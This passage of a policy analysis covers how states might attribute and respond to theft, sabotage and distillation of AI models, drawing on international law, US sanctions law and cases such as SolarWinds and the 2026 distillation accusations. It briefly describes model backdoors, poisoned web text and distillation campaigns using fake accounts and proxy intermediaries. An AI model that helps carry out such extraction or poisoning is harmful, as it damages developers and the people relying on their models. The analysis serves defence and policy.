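The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Governments generally accept the articles, which are not a treaty, as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that is legally its own breaches an obligation that binds it at the time.

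Identifying the hacker does not settle whether a state is responsible. If officers of an intelligence service steal a model's weights in their official capacity, the theft is the state's act, even if they exceeded their orders. A private hacker's theft is the state's act only if the hacker was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in a case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. As Malik and colleagues describe the ruling, the state must have "effective control" of the specific operation, and even financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operation as a whole was not enough. A state can also become responsible afterwards by acknowledging and adopting the act as its own, but a government that quietly bought stolen weights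 from a criminal gang would probably not be responsible for the theft.

AI agents don't change these rules. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that when a state organ deploys an autonomous system, the state is responsible whether a person or a machine chose the individual action. A country would not be responsible for a private company's runaway agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face, just because the company is based there. Its government would have to have directed or controlled the operation.

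Blaming a government requires linking it to the hacker, which adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators are 75 percent sure that a particular contractor stole the weights and, if it did, 60 percent sure that its government ordered the theft. The chance that the government is responsible is then only 45 percent. The figure is lower still if the incident might not have been an attack at all, as when a training run fails for no clear reason.

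Tracing an attack to a country's servers does little to prove that its government was responsible. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 study by independent experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, treats the fact that an operation came from government computers as "usually insufficient evidence" against that government. In 2021, a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, took a similar view of attacks launched from a country's territory. The group added that states should substantiate their accusations, but this does not oblige them to publish evidence. The UK government holds that states have no general legal obligation to disclose the information behind an accusation. A government can therefore lawfully accuse a rival while keeping its intercepts secret.

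### Countermeasures and the innocent accused

A countermeasure allows an injured state to suspend one of its own obligations towards the offender. For example, it might freeze assets that a treaty protects, or disrupt servers running a stolen model. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles (2001) lists the limits. Countermeasures may not involve force, must be proportionate and must target only the responsible state. They should also be as reversible as possible. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

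Countermeasures are meant to make the offender stop and repair the harm, not to punish it, so they fit poorly with a policy of deterrence by punishment. A state may announce that it will take countermeasures until a thief deletes its copies of the stolen files and pays compensation, but not that it will continue them after that. It is hard to prove that every copy is gone, so the two sides would probably disagree about when the countermeasures had to end.

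The Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the case. *Scenario 21*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, applies this to a false flag. State A cripples State B's power grid and plants clues that point to State C. B's intelligence services confirm the false trail, and B retaliates by blacking out C. B has then broken international law, and its honest mistake is no defence. CCDCOE's *Note on the structure of articles* adds that this holds even if B's judgement was reasonable on the evidence it had. A is responsible for attacking B but not for B's attack on C, and tricking B into that attack is not a separate violation.

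If the dispute reached a court, B would have to prove its case against C. There is no fixed standard of proof, but international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", which CCDCOE takes to mean that the claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. Evidence that makes C's guilt 75 percent likely might satisfy a court. But the accused state is innocent in a quarter of such cases, and any countermeasure against it is then unlawful, even if no court ever learns that it was innocent.

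At least 15 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, accept that countermeasures can apply to cyber operations, while China, Brazil and Cuba have been cautious. Estonia says allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France disagrees, so a small country with one leading AI company could not count on its allies being able to do so lawfully.

Unfriendly but lawful acts are called retorsion. The Commission's examples include limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and ending voluntary aid. Retorsion breaks no legal obligation, so a state can lawfully use it even against a target that turns out to be innocent. However, an embargo that violates a trade agreement is not retorsion and would need some other legal justification.

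### Does tampering with a private company's model break international law?

An injured state can take countermeasures only if the tampering broke international law, and it is doubtful that theft does. Almost every country bans espionage in its domestic law, but no treaty bans it between states in peacetime. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the prevailing view is that customary law does not prohibit economic espionage either. Experts disagree on whether the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty, TRIPS, protects trade secrets from foreign spies. In 2015 the G20 countries pledged not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial advantage, but this was a political promise and would not clearly cover a model stolen for military use.

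The opposing argument concerns how the spy gets in. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that an espionage purpose does not make an otherwise unlawful intrusion lawful, though a minority thought it does for some operations. Buchan, in *Cyber Espionage and International Law*, goes further and argues that general principles of international law and several specialised bodies of law already restrict cyber espionage. *Cyber espionage*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, agrees that general principles apply but finds them poorly defined in cyberspace.

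The United States would find it hard to argue that stealing model weights violates international law. In 2020 the Defense Department's top lawyer said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory. In 2021 the United States added that remote operations on another state's computers can be unlawful but are not always. If American officials now called the copying of a private company's files a breach of sovereignty, other governments could say the same about American spying.

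The case against altering a model is stronger because the attack changes something in the victim's country. CCDCOE treats an operation that stops computer systems from working as a possible violation of sovereignty. Sabotage that shut down a model used by hospitals or government offices could qualify. A slight loss of programming skill is less likely to qualify because the model still works, and so is a dormant backdoor, because it may have had no effect yet. The separate ban on intervention covers coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, but making a company's product worse does not obviously coerce a government.

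Planting poisoned text on a public website is harder to call unlawful because the attacker never enters the developer's computers. The UN experts said states should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions", including backdoors, in technology products. This phrase describes model subversion fairly well, but the norm is voluntary, so breaking it would not justify countermeasures.

International law is least helpful where the evidence is likely to be best. A major theft of weights may be traceable but probably doesn't violate international law, while a harmful backdoor is more likely to violate it but there may be no suspect. In both cases, a government would have to rely mostly on retorsion and domestic law.

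### From a private warning to the use of force

A **private warning** requires the least confidence and no legal standard applies to it. The UN experts advise an affected state to notify the country an attack appears to come from, and say that notification does not imply that the country is responsible. A government could therefore send the same message to two suspects. However, the real culprit would learn that someone has noticed and may have time to destroy evidence.

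**Public blame** also has no fixed standard in US law. The decision is political, and the main constraint is the risk of being wrong in public. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), separates the technical, legal and political sides of attribution. A government can say that a foreign intelligence service copied a file without claiming that this broke international law.

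**Export controls** require more evidence, though not proof. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts the sale of American technology, such as advanced chips, to listed organisations. Officials can add an organisation if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. If a laboratory suspected of theft has military links, they could list it for those links without deciding whether it committed the theft.

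**Financial sanctions** for cyberattacks rest on Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015. It allows the Treasury to freeze the property of people it determines were responsible for, or complicit in, certain foreign cyber activities that pose a significant threat to the United States. These include stealing trade secrets and seriously disrupting computers. Treasury officials need only a reason to believe someone qualifies, and they can rely on classified evidence. Courts overturn a decision only if it is arbitrary, lacks substantial support or is otherwise unlawful, so 75 percent confidence would normally be more than enough.

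The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) specifically targets the theft of American trade secrets. At least once a year, the president must report on foreign people and organisations that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft that also poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of 12 listed penalties on each organisation, such as freezing its property or barring American investment in it. For individuals, the act requires an asset freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive any of these penalties in the national interest, and the law expires in January 2030.

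Two features of the act help when nobody can prove who the thief was. "Knowingly" includes people who should have known, and the penalties apply to those who benefited from a theft as well as those who carried it out. If a watermark showed that a foreign company was running stolen weights, the United States could sanction the company without establishing who stole them, provided that the company should have known where they came from. But the act covers only theft, so it would not apply to someone who poisoned a model, and it would apply to distillation only if a model's learned abilities count as a trade secret.

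The government first used the act in February 2026, more than three years after it became law. According to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight secret hacking tools between 2022 and 2025. The department sanctioned one person and two entities connected with Operation Zero, the Russian broker involved. The Treasury used Executive Order 13694 against the same network, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Williams had already pleaded guilty, so this unusually well-proven case does not show whether the government would use the act when the thief's identity is uncertain.

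An **indictment** requires probable cause, which can be less than a 50 percent chance of guilt, but Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to bring charges only if they expect their admissible evidence to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. An intercepted conversation that convinces the president may be too secret to use in court. Prosecutors also have to charge particular people or companies, so evidence that an unidentified person in a ministry was responsible is not enough.

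US law on **cyber operations** depends more on the president's judgement than on a standard of proof. A 2018 defence act lets the president authorise military action in foreign networks after determining that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the United States. One theft might not amount to a campaign. For covert action by an intelligence agency, the president must find that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must inform Congress. If the operation would breach an obligation to the target state, international law also requires that the state actually be responsible.

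**Force** requires the strongest evidence. The UN Charter allows a state to use it in self-defence only against an armed attack. Copying a file is not an armed attack, but subverting a model might be if it caused many deaths. The International Court of Justice has been strict about evidence in such cases. After a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf in 1988, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching known Iranian mines, but in 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

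### How sure is sure enough?

Legal standards tell a government what it may do, not whether acting is wise. A simple rule helps with that. Let B be the benefit of responding against the right party, compared with doing nothing, and C the harm of responding against the wrong one. If the government's confidence is p, it expects to gain p × B and lose (1 − p) × C. It should act if the gain is larger, which works out as

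confidence > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken response would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, a government should respond only when it is more than 50 percent sure of the suspect's guilt. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 percent. Counting the good done by a correct response as 1, a government that is 75 percent sure expects to gain 0.75 and lose 0.25 in the first case, so it should respond. In the second case, the expected loss rises to 2.25 and it should hold back. At 75 percent, responding is worthwhile only if a mistake would do less than three times as much harm as a correct response would do good.

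The table applies the rule to each response, using invented figures for the harm of a mistake. Real figures would depend on the suspect and the severity of the response.

| Response | Harm if wrong ÷ benefit if right | Confidence needed | Justified at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 0.25 | 20% | Yes |
| Public blame | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Export controls | 1.5 | 60% | Yes |
| Financial sanctions | 2 | 67% | Yes |
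| Indictment | 4 | 80% | No |
| Cyber operation | 9 | 90% | No |
| Force | 99 | 99% | No |

The confidence figure is uncertain. In the earlier example with three suspects, the 75 percent figure depends on the assumption that B planted A's marks in half of its operations. If B always did so, the figure would be only 61 percent. Public blame is justified at either figure, but sanctions are justified only at the higher one, so the decision to impose them depends on a guess about how often B forges evidence.

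A government can also lower the threshold by choosing a response that does less damage if it is wrong. An export ban that officials can lift next month is easier to justify than a cyberattack that destroys data. The government could also penalise something easier to prove. If investigators are 75 percent sure that a company stole a model but 98 percent sure that it is running a copy, the evidence supports a penalty for knowingly using stolen weights much better than a penalty for theft, though they still have to show that the company should have known the weights were stolen.

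The risk of counter-retaliation also makes a mistaken response more harmful. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, for instance, authorises penalties against people and organisations involved in sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory. If future attackers are watching, a correct response may also prevent later attacks, which is one reason a government may want to commit itself in advance.

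### What governments have declared

The United States has said that it values its AI models, but it has been less clear about what it would do to someone who stole one. Gekker and colleagues trace the policy to a national security memorandum of October 2024, which made protecting American AI from foreign spies a top intelligence priority. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation, but as of July 2026 the United States had still not clearly committed to respond.

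Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the United States could impose sanctions on China over the "theft" of American models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). But in mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

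In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing consequences for what it called illicit extraction from American models. The recommendation came from members of Congress and did not commit the president to anything. At the end of the month, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

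In its published position on international law in cyberspace, the UK reserves the right to take countermeasures against cyber operations in general, without singling out AI models. It says the countermeasures need not be symmetrical, so it could respond to a cyberattack by non-cyber means. It also treats public blame as a policy choice, to be made case by case.

Since 2019, the European Union has had a sanctions framework that lets it freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for cyberattacks with a significant effect on the EU or its members, and ban individuals from entering. The framework applies to attacks on information systems generally, so it could cover a break-in at an AI company. Sanctions on individuals are separate from blaming a state, which each member government decides for itself, so the framework is useful when the EU knows which hackers were involved but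 not who gave the orders.

China has objected to the American threats. The state-run China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) within a week of Bessent's remarks. In 2015, China and the United States each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That promise would cover a model stolen to help a company, but whether it would cover one stolen for the armed forces is less clear, and it does not cover sabotage.

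### A proposed strategy for deterring AI theft and sabotage

Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide on its responses before a major incident. They propose a detailed, mostly classified plan that would tell government departments how to respond to different attacks. They also propose a shorter, deliberately less specific public declaration that would give adversaries a reason to expect consequences.

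The plan would use graduated responses, and researchers outside government could first work out how severe the response should be to stolen weights, sabotaged infrastructure, a compromised supplier or the coercion of a company's staff. They could also examine which legal powers exist, which new ones Congress would need to add, and how rivals would probably interpret each threat. Officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense would then have to agree on a policy, which no office is currently responsible for producing. Because companies own the models, the plan would also have to set out what they must do and what help they can expect.

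The proposal calls for the government to decide how it will act on its own judgement when the accused denies responsibility, but it does not specify how confident officials should be before each response. This is a serious gap, because departments that agree on the penalty for theft could still spend weeks arguing about whether 75 percent confidence is enough.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that a public declaration could backfire. By calling certain AI systems strategic assets, a government shows adversaries which targets are valuable and may suggest that they are poorly protected. It could reduce this risk by improving security first, or by wording the threat to cover advanced technology in general.

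It is unclear how highly the consulted experts ranked a national deterrence strategy. The summary table puts it first in importance among ten priorities, but in the section describing it, it is labelled tenth. The scores came from a workshop of 14 people, so even a first place would show only that a small group thought it important. The strategy is not among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

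### Red lines or deliberate ambiguity

A red line is a public promise to respond to a particular act. It appeals because it gives a potential thief reason to expect consequences. If the United States announced that it would impose sanctions on anyone who stole an unreleased model, a foreign intelligence service could no longer assume that Washington had not considered how to respond.

Uncertain guilt makes such promises risky. Suppose the government draws that line, a theft follows, and investigators are only 55 percent sure of the culprit. The government must then either punish someone on weak evidence or appear to have been bluffing. A third country could also pose as a rival and cross the line to provoke a response against that rival. Some attackers would stay just outside the line, for instance by distilling a model instead of stealing it. A red line against backdoors would be hard to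 enforce because an attacker could plant one without anyone noticing.

A vague threat avoids these problems by leaving the government free to choose a response that fits the evidence. A cautious attacker may expect a harsher response than the government would choose, but a bold one may mistake vagueness for indifference, especially if the government did not respond to earlier thefts. A vague threat also does little to prepare allies or companies, which might need to act quickly.

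A government could state which acts it will respond to and that it will act on high confidence rather than courtroom proof, while keeping the exact penalty and its intelligence methods secret. It could also promise to penalise anyone found knowingly using stolen weights, whoever took them. That would give thieves and buyers a definite reason for caution without obliging the government to retaliate against a state it is only 55 percent sure is guilty.

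## Have public blame and punishment curbed state hacking?

State hacking has sometimes fallen after public blame and punishment, but the falls did not last, and it is hard to show that the threat of either caused them. The best evidence that blame and punishment can work comes from China's commercial espionage between 2014 and 2016. Russia's record after two major operations is less encouraging. The closest AI case is the American accusation that Chinese companies distilled US models on a huge scale, which has so far led to much blame but very little punishment.

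### China's promise of 2015

Exposure alone had little effect on one Chinese military hacking unit. The unit paused for about three months after the security firm Mandiant described its operations in February 2013, then resumed with different tools. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with breaking into five American companies and a steelworkers' union. China never handed them over, and it pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity in protest.

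In August 2015, news leaked that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. President Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September, he and President Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The promise did not cover spying for political or military purposes.

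*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, counted 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Of those break-ins, 182 were in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

This large drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The timing fits the indictments better than the summit, but it also fits changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private profit. FireEye credited these reforms together with public exposure and American pressure.

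The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye noted that the remaining operations were more focused. If, for example, break-ins fell from 100 a month to 50 while the share FireEye detected fell from 60 percent to 20 percent, its count would drop from 60 to 10, suggesting a decline of five-sixths when the real decline was half. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported that Chinese-linked groups tried to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the promise.

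By late 2018, US officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise. That December, prosecutors charged two hackers with breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems, and said the two worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping the promise. Theft also may never have fallen as far as it seemed, because some of the work had moved from the army to the ministry's more careful hackers.

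The threat of sanctions probably reduced one kind of theft for a year or two. The threat came with a specific demand, which Xi could meet without admitting anything.

### NotPetya and SolarWinds

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence, the GRU, released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It wiped computers in Ukraine and then spread around the world, shutting down systems at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

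Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack in February 2018, eight months after it happened. The US Treasury announced sanctions in March, but these also covered election interference, and the GRU had already been under American sanctions since 2016. In 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers in an indictment that also covered the attack on the Winter Olympics.

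No Russian attack since NotPetya has caused as much damage worldwide, but the GRU has kept attacking. It disrupted thousands of websites in Georgia in 2019. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, GRU hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, which also cut off remote monitoring of German wind turbines. Fear of punishment may be one reason these attacks spread much less than NotPetya. But NotPetya had also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, so the GRU had reason to control its next weapons better whatever the United States did.

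The SolarWinds operation was espionage, and it more closely resembles the subversion of an AI model. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into the systems of SolarWinds, an American software company, and hid a backdoor in an update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid. About 18,000 customers installed the update from March 2020 onwards, and the SVR exploited its access at nine US government agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody noticed until December, when FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

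In April 2021 the United States publicly blamed the SVR for hacking, expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six technology companies and barred American banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. Six weeks later, Microsoft reported that the same hackers had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations. In January 2024, Microsoft found that the hackers had been reading the email of some of its senior executives.

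Sanctions were unlikely to end the SVR's spying, because stealing government secrets is its job. The United States does the same, so American officials had to object to the scale of the operation and the burden on private companies rather than to spying itself. That left Russia with no clear rule to follow. The sanctions might have made the SVR choose its targets more carefully, but no public evidence shows that they did.

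### Constant contact instead of threats

Cases like these led some strategists to give up on punishment. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence suits weapons that states mostly keep in reserve, whereas states use cyber operations every day. Because everyone's networks are connected, adversaries are always in contact, and a state that holds back loses advantage to its rivals. Attackers can also accumulate gains through many steps, each too small to justify serious retaliation.

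Their alternative, later called persistent engagement, is to interfere continuously with the adversary's operations. A military cyber force looks for the other side's hackers in foreign networks, exposes their tools and disrupts their servers, so that the hackers spend time on defence and repairs. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018. On the day of that year's midterm elections, it reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

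Persistent engagement has an advantage when guilt is uncertain, because Cyber Command does not need to show who stole a particular file before it disrupts servers that a hacking group is known to use. But it must know which servers the group uses, so the approach offers little protection against someone who posts poisoned text on an ordinary website.

The evidence that Cyber Command's new strategy works is no better than the evidence that punishment works. The SVR entered SolarWinds' network in 2019, a year after the strategy changed, and remained undetected for over a year. Cyber Command may not yet have been engaging widely enough, but supporters who argue this are making the same excuse as defenders of deterrence who say that the sanctions were too weak.

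### Attacks that never happened

Defenders of deterrence point out that no state has used a cyberattack to black out the United States for weeks or kill thousands of people. Lindsay's argument about size helps explain this, because the victim of a catastrophic attack would investigate thoroughly and could retaliate with missiles as well as sanctions. On this view, widespread minor hacking is a sign that deterrence works, since attackers stay below the level at which they expect a violent response. Fischerkeller and Harknett largely accept this but object to applying the same logic to hacking below that level.

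But states may have other reasons for restraint. Catastrophic attacks are hard to carry out, and a government that is not at war may see no point in one. Some states may be waiting. American agencies warned in 2024 that the Volt Typhoon hackers had positioned themselves inside US infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a future crisis.

Even if deterrence does prevent the most severe cyberattacks, it protects AI models only from tampering of that severity, such as subverting a model that controls weapons.

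Deterrence is hard to evaluate because of a selection problem. When it succeeds, there is no incident to study. Suppose 50 foreign intelligence services could steal a certain model, 40 of them would try if there were no threat of punishment, and the threat deters 30 of those 40. Researchers will find at most ten thefts, and each will look like a case in which deterrence failed. They would find the same thefts if only ten services had ever wanted the model and the threat had deterred none of them.

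Public accusations are an even narrower sample, because governments make them only after an attack has occurred, someone has noticed it and officials have decided to speak. A list of indictments therefore cannot show how often deterrence succeeds. A better test would compare acts that a threat covers with similar acts that it does not. The 2015 promise comes closest to allowing this comparison. It covered commercial theft but not political spying, so a fall in commercial theft alone would be good evidence that it worked. But outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, because a stolen engine design, for example, may be meant for an airliner or a fighter.

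### Six companies named for distillation

Distillation, though not strictly covert tampering, is the closest AI case because the United States has publicly named the companies it holds responsible and threatened to punish them.

Developers made the first accusations in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that the campaigns were growing. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

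A White House memo followed in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes it as a warning shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing. Lawfare doubted that the plan would leave Chinese laboratories "shaking in their boots".

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made the accusation much more specific. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

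Much of the advisory describes how the companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide a customer's location. When a model's developer blocked one route, the companies allegedly switched to another automatically. For most of the companies, the agencies list which American models they used and for what. They say, for example, that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

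The allegations are detailed, but the passages that make them present conclusions rather than records an outsider could check. Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of this, but not how DeepSeek could have used those two American models by mid-2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence.

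The main accusation may still be true despite such mistakes. The developers had reported similar campaigns months earlier, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) mentions an illicit distillation case involving its most capable class of models, which is consistent with the claim about Moonshot. But the agencies probably relied on the developers' records, so their account may not be independent of the developers' own.

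### How far the accusation reaches the Chinese state

The agencies are much less sure about the Chinese government than about the companies. They write, without giving evidence, that the campaigns took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the US intelligence community's analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word that way, they could be allowing up to a 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know.

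Awareness is also a weak charge, because knowing what a company is doing does not make a government legally responsible for it.

Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government encouraged distillation rather than ordered it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. A separate Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This directly links part of the Chinese state to distillation, but does not show that the state directed the six companies.

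The United States could name companies with some confidence while leaving the Chinese government's role open. It could then restrict a company's access to American technology without proving Beijing's involvement. Naming companies is less useful for getting Beijing to stop the practice, since Chinese officials can deny involvement while defending the companies.

### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the day after the advisory appeared. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. Just Security's article suggests that restrictions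 on critical minerals are the most serious option, because the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths.

In the longer Chinese statement, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the Commerce Ministry objected to security agencies issuing the advisory at all and accused Washington of tying particular companies' interests to national security. It also called the regional restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

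After the companies were named, Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about papers in which its researchers describe training on GPT-4's answers, and Z.AI did not immediately comment on reports that its next model was late.

The ministry's reply shows why the 2015 promise would be difficult to repeat. In 2015, China denied stealing trade secrets but agreed that governments should not steal them. It does not agree that distillation is wrong. According to AsiaOne's account of the Reuters investigation, Chinese officials said at talks in Chengdu in July 2026 that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

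### Little punishment, and some change

The United States had come close to a tougher response before the advisory. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held back in June to avoid friction with Beijing. The wish for good relations weakened the US response in this case, whereas in 2015 an approaching summit had given Washington a deadline to use against China.

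The November restrictions had other grounds. On 24 November, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with the data-centre operator Megaspeed to its Entity List (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Its stated reason was a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that a diversion occurred.

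Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. The three agencies nevertheless accuse it of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Because it was listed for a different reason, stopping distillation would not have removed the penalty, and losing access to chips made cheap training data more attractive.

A rule that took effect on 19 November has the same weakness. It limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This may hurt them badly, but the rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, so it gives them no reason to stop distilling. Just Security's article proposes sanctions that would depend on whether a company distils. They would start with the Entity List and grow more severe in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them, such as a verifiable end to the campaigns.

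Naming the companies did not stop them. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is far more than the total for all three companies in the February disclosure. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has since blamed seven Chinese laboratories, again including DeepSeek and Moonshot, for attacks carried out since February. Better detection could account for some of the increase, but repeated accusations against the same companies give little reason to think that blame discouraged them.

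Chinese AI development has shown signs of slowing since the advisory, more because of denial than punishment. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American developers' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, though that explanation comes from one anonymous person. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it also loses overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes pressure from both the US government and American developers, so their effects are hard to separate.

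Some of the new safeguards target distillation specifically. Anthropic now restricts users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, as Zhou explains. The three agencies also advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, to make the resulting training data less useful. Misidentification is a risk here too, because a developer that suspects the wrong account will quietly give an honest customer worse answers.

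Safeguards that flag unusual volume, such as millions of exchanges, will also miss smaller efforts. Reuters found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set for one of Alibaba's models.

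## How far can a lab's own security put attackers off?

A lab's security can keep out ordinary criminals and make theft slow and risky for an employee, but the leading labs cannot yet count on stopping a determined intelligence service. Security also protects model weights much better than research ideas, because a terabyte of weights is hard to move unnoticed, while an engineer can carry an idea out in their head.

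Denial needs no culprit, because a server that blocks unauthorised copying blocks everyone. An attacker with no fear of punishment will go ahead only if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a model's weights are worth $100 million to a foreign government and trying to steal them costs $10 million. With a 50 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $50 million, so the attempt is worthwhile. If better security cuts the chance to 5 percent, the expected gain falls to $5 million, which is less than the attempt costs. But if the weights are worth $1 billion, security has to push the chance of success below 1 percent to deter the same attempt. Any fear of punishment also discourages the attacker, so security and the threat of punishment reinforce each other.

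States can often attack more cheaply than outsiders assume. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that states build up reusable tools and knowledge of software flaws, so one more operation costs them relatively little. They can also try repeatedly, and an attack with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

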